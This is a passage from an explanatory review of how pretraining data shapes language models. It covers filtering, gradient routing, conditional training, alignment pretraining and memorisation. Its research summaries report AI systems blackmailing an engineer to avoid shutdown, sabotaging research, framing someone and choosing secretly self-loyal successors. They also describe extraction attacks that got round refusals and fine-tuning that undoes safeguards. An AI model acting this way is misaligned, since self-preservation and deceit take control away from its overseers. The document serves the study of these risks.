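Rathi and Radford tested the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering general ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions.

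Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are being used harmfully. In an extra test that supports this, the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects about as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse the whole filtered subject, but would struggle to set different rules for different parts of it.

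### Training on dangerous text and then removing the result

Some newer methods keep the dangerous text in training and control where the model stores what it learns from it. Each training example produces a gradient, small corrections to the parameters that would make the model better at predicting that example. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directs the corrections from flagged text to a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer sets the parameters in that part to zero, which removes most of the dangerous knowledge.

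*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. They switched that part off during training on some of the non-biology articles so that the model would learn to work without it.

The main advantage of gradient routing is that it tolerates labelling errors. If a filter misses a harmful document, the whole network learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the network soon comes to handle the harmful subject, so it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unflagged documents. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unflagged,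 the rest of the network learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from just under a million.

A model trained with gradient routing needed about as much data to relearn biology as one trained on filtered data. In the Wikipedia experiment, it needed 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after unlearning. Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also raised the requirement to 92 million tokens, while filtering out only biology raised it to 85 million. Gradient routing preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broader filter did, but it slowed general learning by 5% or 6%, which would be expensive for a large model.

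In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Developers can switch each module on or off after training, so a single training run can replace several models trained on differently filtered data. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off the modules had nearly the same effect as filtering.

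When half the labels were missing, the modular model did better than the filtered one. Its knowledge of the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model about 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. But an ordinary model has already learned a lot by the 60% point, so neither method works well when so many labels are missing.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning text needed to undo the safeguard from 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million, a factor of 20. For the smallest model, the factor was only 3. The method also had no advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer attack, when the model did at least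 as well on medical questions as one trained with token filtering.

### The protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers of some open biological models have therefore left viral sequences out of the training data.

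Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The largest unfiltered models were much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations. Filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones.

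However, filtering reduced knowledge of some viruses much more than of others. Retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's decline in predicting viral sequences. Its predictions of mutation effects for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability at every model size. The model with 3 billion parameters was the most expensive to fine-tune, taking 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and costing $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, though the cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models.

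### Why the results differ

The attacks in the protein study and *Deep Ignorance* took similar amounts of compute, though the two studies seem to contradict each other. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run against the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 13 exaFLOPs (13 billion billion operations), and restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24. O'Brien and colleagues judged filtering against earlier safeguards, which were far weaker, while Maiwald and colleagues judged it against what an attacker could afford. Both judgements are fair, but the second matters more to someone deciding whether to release a model.

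Other experiments on document filtering gave very different figures:

| Experiment | Model size | What the filter removed | Tokens that undid it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million | Exam questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | 85 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical web pages | 0.10 million | Loss on medical papers |
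| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Loss on viral sequences |

Protein tokens are single amino acids and are not comparable with words, but even among the text experiments, the number of tokens needed to catch up differs by a factor of about 3,000. Model size can't explain this, because Glarou and Jaggi also needed only 0.12 million tokens for a model about as large as the Wikipedia one. A likelier reason is that the unfiltered models, which the filtered ones had to match, were not equally well prepared for their tests. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia biology and was tested on more of it, so the filtered model had a lot to catch up on. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages but was tested on research papers. A little fine-tuning on papers would teach a filtered model their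 style as well as their content, and so close the gap quickly.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. A model's parameters can be rewritten in forms that give identical answers but respond differently to fine-tuning. In their experiments, changing the form made the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* learn almost as fast as the unfiltered one, and made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

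This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The attacks lasted only 293 steps, and the altered filtered model reached 54% on questions held back from the fine-tuning, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one. But the result shows that slow relearning in one test doesn't prove that the model will resist a different attack.

Access to the removed material also matters. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding them. Dangerous text is harder to assemble, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had filtered out. Those documents came from the public web, however, so withholding the collection mainly means that others would have to repeat the work of selecting them.

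An attacker may not need the removed material to restore a filtered model's abilities. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and this alone closed 63% of its gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. Scale AI, with Princeton University and others, reported that harmful knowledge may persist inside filtered biology models and that common techniques can recover it. The text models in *Deep Ignorance* gained nothing from fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but general articles are a weak test. Ordinary virology papers would be a closer equivalent to the non-viral protein data.

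The effect of scale is also unclear. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their original training data to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller one. All of these models are tiny compared with frontier models, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how a filter would hold up at that scale.

### The dual-use objection

Much of the knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon also helps people develop vaccines, so removing it from the training data makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers. Removing only the most obviously dangerous documents does less damage, but a capable model might work out the missing parts from the biology that remains.

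Filtering out one subject can also weaken a model in neighbouring subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi used filtering alone to remove the most medical fifth of the training text, their largest model's loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, although biology was not a target. This was a very broad cut, and token filtering can be more selective, but Rathi and Radford still found a small decline in biology performance when they used it.

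One answer, suggested by Rathi and Radford, is to release a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. They found that a developer could add the removed knowledge back fairly efficiently. They say that this would still be expensive for an attacker, but the protein study suggests that computing time would be a small part of that expense, so the protection would have to come mainly from preventing attackers from getting the training text.

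Removable modules are a neater solution because a company can train one model and turn on its virology knowledge only for approved laboratories. However, Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate capabilities that overlap heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) singles out computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

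Neither answer helps with open-weight models, since everyone who downloads one gets the same version. This complicates the case for filtering, because open-weight developers need it more than companies that keep their models private. Those companies can also monitor use and block dangerous requests, while open-weight developers have few other safeguards. But a filter on an open-weight model takes the knowledge away from all of its users, including the scientists.

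### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Casper and colleagues argue that the effects of filtering last longer when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a simple tendency, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A plausible reason, offered by O'Brien and colleagues, is that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A model needs no special facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, and it can learn to do so from almost any part of its training data.

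Experiments on toxicity fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Two earlier studies found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training, perhaps because the models were trained on too little harmful text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford expect their method to extend to text that might encourage misbehaviour in AI systems, but they didn't test this, and such misbehaviour looks more like a tendency than a body of facts.

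The evidence on broad and niche subjects is weaker. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but say that results may depend on how a developer builds the filter. The protein study only partly supports broad filters. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the damage to viral predictions by only 1.6 times. The narrower filters also worked on the virus families they targeted, with little effect on others.

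A broad filter also protects each topic less well than it protects the whole field, because an attacker who wants only one topic needs less compute than it would take to undo the entire filter. In the same 650-million-parameter model, after a filter had removed every viral protein, restoring performance on a group of dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, while restoring it on a large group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria took 4.1 to 4.6.

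## Labelling and adding data instead of removing it

Filtering works less well on tendencies, such as rudeness, than on facts. To change a tendency, a developer can instead keep the unwanted text and label it, rewrite it, or add better examples beside it. One reason to use these methods is that removing toxic text has drawbacks.

### What toxicity filters cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. For some models, they removed documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. The strictest filter kept 61% of the web corpus C4 and roughly halved the model's rate of toxic output, for example from 42% to 20% after harmless prompts.

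The team then fine-tuned the models to recognise toxic text, and the strictly filtered one scored 5% lower on average than the unfiltered one. Most of the drop came from hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. Scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity fell by 2.7%, perhaps only because the model had fewer documents to learn from. The loosest filter, which removed 2% of documents, lowered scores very little but left toxic output unchanged. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 instead improved recognition, which might suit someone building a moderation tool, but it also raised toxic output by 16%.

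Training on toxic text may also make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an early model from Ai2, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes. They used Perspective API to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100.

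| Correction | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 10% model started out more toxic but was less toxic after every correction. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model was with strong steering, and there was less damage to general text prediction (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). The 2.6 in the last row is less impressive because steering that hard raised the loss to 3.23.

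Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If v<sub>i</sub> is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

E<sub>i</sub> = max |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>| over all other concepts j.

An entanglement value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself. At a value near 1, pushing the model away from that concept also disturbs another one. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in training were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore have no direction that steers it away from toxicity without disturbing other concepts. The evidence for this in Olmo-1B is modest. Simple classifiers reading the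 model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the training mix included 25% 4chan text.

The experiment doesn't show that developers should stop filtering. It compared no added toxic text with 5% or more, far above the share of hateful or violent pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, so it didn't test the range in which most real filters operate. The benefit also depends on someone applying the correction, because the model is more toxic without it. The evidence on deliberate attacks is even weaker. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model and 46% of the time against the clean model, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could be chance.

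### Labelling text as good or bad

Conditional training keeps all the text but tells the model which parts are unwanted. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested it on toxicity in four steps:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data.
2. Software puts a control token in front of each sentence, a "good" marker if the score is acceptable and a "bad" marker if it isn't.
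3. The model trains on everything in the usual way, learning to predict the markers as well as the words.
4. In use, the developer puts the "good" marker before the text that the model is about to write.

Ordinary training maximises the log probability of a document's sentences, log π(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>). Conditional training maximises log π(c<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>n</sub>, x<sub>n</sub>), where the marker c<sub>i</sub> labels sentence x<sub>i</sub> as acceptable or unacceptable. The model learns what both kinds of sentence look like, and the marker determines which kind it generates.

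In models with 124 million parameters, labelling lowered the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and performance on a reading test was slightly better than with ordinary training. Filtering also reduced toxicity a lot, but it hurt general ability more on two of the study's three tasks. Labelling worked better when it started earlier. On a second task, avoiding personal details, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth.

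The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so the figures would exclude any kind of toxicity it misses. The protection was also incomplete, because another model searching for prompts that provoke toxic replies kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds. The conditionally trained model still did far better than the ordinary one.

Google quickly adopted the idea for PaLM 2, its main language model in 2023, and advertised the model's "built-in control over toxic generation". According to Korbak and colleagues, PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pre-training data.

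The drawback is that the model still learns the unwanted material, along with a label for retrieving it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert the "good" label, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use the "bad" one. That makes the method unsuitable for knowledge about weapons. This drawback matters less for abusive language, since people who want insults can easily write their own.

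### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while changing what a model learns from them. They scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little harmful content as possible. A small Llama model then rewrote pages that scored between 1 and 3, adding context. For example, it turned a picture-gallery page for a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

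The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into articles on the ethics of the requested behaviour, calling the articles "moral education". In addition, they scattered a warning tag through harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

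To test this, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave each one safety fine-tuning, after which nearly every harmful request failed. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to weaken the effects of safety training, and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
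| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added, with the search program | About 8% |

Training on safe pages alone gave the worst result, probably because the model had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it. Lack of exposure doesn't always have this effect, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions well. Each later row of the table keeps the additions from the rows above it, so the table can't show how well moral education would work alone. Anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out the search program, so 20% is a better guide than 8% to the protection such a model would have. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

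Maini and colleagues found no rise in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, though they acknowledge in their introduction "modest impacts on helpfulness" from excessive refusals.

Several of the same researchers then studied when to introduce these interventions in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% was safe text alone, and the rewritten pages and refusals were added after that. Before any fine-tuning, the model that saw only safe text was again the least safe, and starting the interventions at 20% or 60% worked best. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. The search program, which relies on the tags, did best when the tags were present from the beginning.

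On this evidence, starting at 20% is a reasonable compromise for a developer who doesn't use the tags. But a later start also means less safety text in total, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity. The benchmarks of general ability gave no reason to avoid an early start, with average scores of 37.2% for a start at 0% and 36.1% for safe text throughout.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

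Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or harm people, from science fiction to safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model trained on such descriptions learns to behave like the systems in them. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed text about AI, about 9% of the pre-training data. The third and fourth used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The systems behave badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

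The test has 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, the one its developers would not want.

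| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team had produced thousands of synthetic documents about the situation in each article question, so the drop from 45% to 9% resembles the effect of coaching for an exam. The textbook questions are a fairer test because the team produced no matching documents for them, and the improvement there was just as large. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

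The results for bad examples are less convincing. Picking at random between two actions would give 50%, so models that score 45% and 51% have little preference either way. Adding stories of badly behaved AI made no difference on the textbook questions. The best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is that the model trained without it scored lower, but the blocklist may also have removed other useful or harmful text.

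Choosing between two answers in a test is also very different from carrying out a long task with tools. The researchers acknowledge this and say that models of this size couldn't manage a more realistic test.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples was also better aligned than the ordinary one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure to bad text can make later correction easier.

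The gap between 34% and 9% might shrink with better post-training. Most of the safety examples at that stage concerned users' harmful requests rather than AI systems that deceive or seek power, and the researchers did no reinforcement learning. The added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely.

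A developer may be able to use the method without repeating pre-training. Adding synthetic documents only in the final 1% of base-model training resulted in a misaligned share of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% from adding them throughout training, and used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the loss of general ability as minimal, which slightly understates it. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by two to four points. When the documents were included throughout training, scores fell by 11 points on both an elementary science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the decline could be noise.

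### Which examples carry over to new situations

Anthropic has used similar methods on its commercial models. In a fictional scenario from 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the scenario, the model was working on its own with tools. The paper argues that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on patterns from pre-training, including fiction about AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

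The team tried the most direct remedy, fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 near-copies of the test scenarios in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With more of these examples, 85 million tokens in all, it fell to about 1%.

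This improvement did not carry over to a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies can therefore hide a problem by removing the symptom that developers know how to measure.

Training did generalize with a different set of examples, conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the results from 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model did best on the broader audit.

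The change of subject only partly explains this success. Before training, Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Training on the advice conversations without that step left misbehaviour at 19%, far worse than training on the near-copies with ethical reasoning. The quality of the answers seems to have mattered at least as much as how different the situations were from the test.

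Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories involved nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

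Variety also helped in reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in the three tests improved slightly faster when ordinary chat exercises included more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed the tools.

Anthropic got these results on its own models, mostly the small and medium ones, and other developers may not get the same benefit. Models also wrote the added text, and a model can pass on hidden traits to other models trained on text it wrote. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

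## Protecting private information in training text

Labels and good examples can change how a model behaves, but they don't remove private details it has already learned. Giving out someone's home address does the same harm however politely the model does it. To protect privacy, developers have to keep such details out of the training data, limit what the model learns from them, or try to remove them from the trained model.

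A model has memorised a passage if training on it made the model unusually likely to produce it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data, without necessarily recovering any of it. Membership inference can also be harmful. For example, if a clinic trained a model on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who could tell that a person's record was in the training data would learn that the person has HIV.

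### What models memorise

Repetition in the training text is one of the strongest influences on memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research also found more memorisation in larger models and with longer prompts. A longer prompt draws out more memorised text because it narrows down what should come next. Millions of letters could begin with "Dear Ms", but the first fifty words of a letter are usually unique to it.

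*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found the same effect of size in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. Both were much better at reproducing the beginning of a repeated excerpt than a passage picked at random from it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text.

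In the usual test for memorisation, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>50</sub>.

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it reproduces a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 61% of the time. An exact match of this length is therefore good evidence of memorisation unless the text is very predictable.

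A short match is much weaker evidence of memorisation, because a good model can guess common phrases. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, an earlier Ai2 model with public training data. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With ten-token endings, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so good guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token endings, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one newer passage, which repeated text from the training data.

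A model can also memorise far more than anyone could extract. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to a newer book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The memorised passage least likely to appear would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to extract.

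The smaller figure better indicates what a stranger could extract from a chatbot. The larger one matters more for open-weight models, because their users can read the exact probabilities and check a guess without waiting for the model to write it.

### Extraction, from GPT-2 to commercial models

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only its output. Some of the passages were rare and sensitive. Their samples also included a lot of software licences and code. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT despite the safety training meant to prevent it.

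The longest extracts from commercial models have come from books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, and the model generated all the text they recovered after that. To avoid counting coincidences, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

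| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. Most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, though they got nearly all of four books from Claude. They told the companies in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems. Much newer models have since replaced all four models they tested.

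Famous books are also an extreme case, because the web has many copies and quotations of them, while most private documents appear once or a few times. The experiment still matters for privacy because it shows that refusals and output filters leave memorised text in the model, and a determined user may be able to extract it.

Most users aren't trying to extract training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested how often models reproduce it under less hostile conditions. The study used three open models, including Olmo 3 32B, and searched each model's full training data for passages of at least 50 tokens that also appear in its output.

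| Prompt | Outputs containing a long passage from training |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| Actual opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure in the last row is for Olmo 3. The team inspected 100 long matches that this model produced without a prompt, and 72 were code or coding exercises, which are unlikely to harm anyone's privacy. However, two of the models reproduced text that appeared only once in the training data, about as often without a prompt as when prompted with the opening of a training document.

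These results suggest that ordinary questions rarely bring out long passages, but Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also left out questions that name a document or its author without quoting the document.

### The dispute over membership inference

The classic method of membership inference, introduced by Reza Shokri and colleagues, uses "shadow models" that imitate the target model. An attacker trains some of them with a particular record and some without it, then checks which group the target resembles. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this works less well on large language models because they are trained on so much text, and on each piece only a few times, so a single record affects the model less.

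Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which membership inference barely beat guessing in most settings. But many researchers used attacks that needed less computation because they didn't train shadow models, so the poor results might have been due to the attacks rather than any real protection in the models.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) tested LiRA, one of the strongest membership inference attacks, on models with up to 1 billion parameters. They trained the attack's reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5.

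Both sides were therefore partly right. Weak attacks had understated the risk, but even a strong attack that needs a lot of compute is often wrong about an individual text. The result may not hold for much larger models, which memorise more but also train on more data.

An average such as AUC can also hide a serious risk to a few people. In the Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues could set a threshold that correctly flagged about 2.7% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only about 0.1% of newer ones. The test missed nearly all of the training data, but a passage it flagged was far more likely than others to be training data. A low average therefore doesn't show that someone is safe if their details appear in an unusual or often repeated text.

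Newer methods combine weak signals from many texts to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset, so they are better suited to auditing a developer's sources than to exposing one person.

### Removing copies

Deduplication is one of the simplest ways to reduce memorisation. Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies, such as the same article with a different date or menu, are harder because comparing every pair of documents would take too long. The 38.7 billion web documents that Ai2 deduplicated for Olmo 3 make about 7.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> pairs.

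The usual solution combines two techniques, MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing:

1. Software breaks each document into short, overlapping runs of words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of different runs that they share, divided by the number found in either.
2. A hash function turns each run into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is s.
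3. The software repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b groups of r numbers.
4. It treats two documents as likely copies if all r numbers agree in at least one group.

All the numbers in one group agree with probability s<sup>r</sup>, so the probability that no group agrees is (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>. The probability of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>.

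With r = 5 and b = 20, two documents match 99.96% of the time if their similarity is 0.8, 47% of the time if it is 0.5, and about 5% of the time if it is 0.3. A developer can move the similarity cut-off by changing r and b. The software stores documents with identical groups together, so it does not have to compare most pairs. The indexes still take up a lot of disk space, which *LSHBloom* (2024) tries to solve.

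*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes deduplication for Marin, an open-source project for training language models. Marin started with 18.71 billion documents from 152 public datasets, containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 12% of the documents (2.33 billion) and 8% of the tokens (2.13 trillion). For Olmo 3, deduplication removed about three quarters of the web documents. The share was probably smaller for Marin because much of its text came from organisations such as Ai2 and NVIDIA, which had already cleaned it.

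In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found a strong relationship between the number of times a passage appears in training and how often a model reproduces it. How much removing copies reduces memorisation is less certain, but work by Barmina and colleagues allows a rough estimate. When they prompted a model called Comma with the openings of training documents, 13.6% of its outputs contained a long passage from the training data, and 5.1% contained one that appeared there only once.

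Repetition therefore seems to account for more than half of the long matches, but a model would probably still reproduce some text after a developer removed all duplicates. The comparison can't show the exact effect of deduplication because Barmina and colleagues didn't retrain Comma on deduplicated data.

Removing copied documents also leaves many repeated passages behind. Ai2 removed copies of web pages from Olmo 3's training data, but the opening of a passage the model reproduced still typically appeared there between 18 and 71 times, depending on the kind of prompt. Similarly, a phone number at the bottom of a thousand different messages stays in all of them, because the messages aren't near copies of each other.

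### Removing personal details

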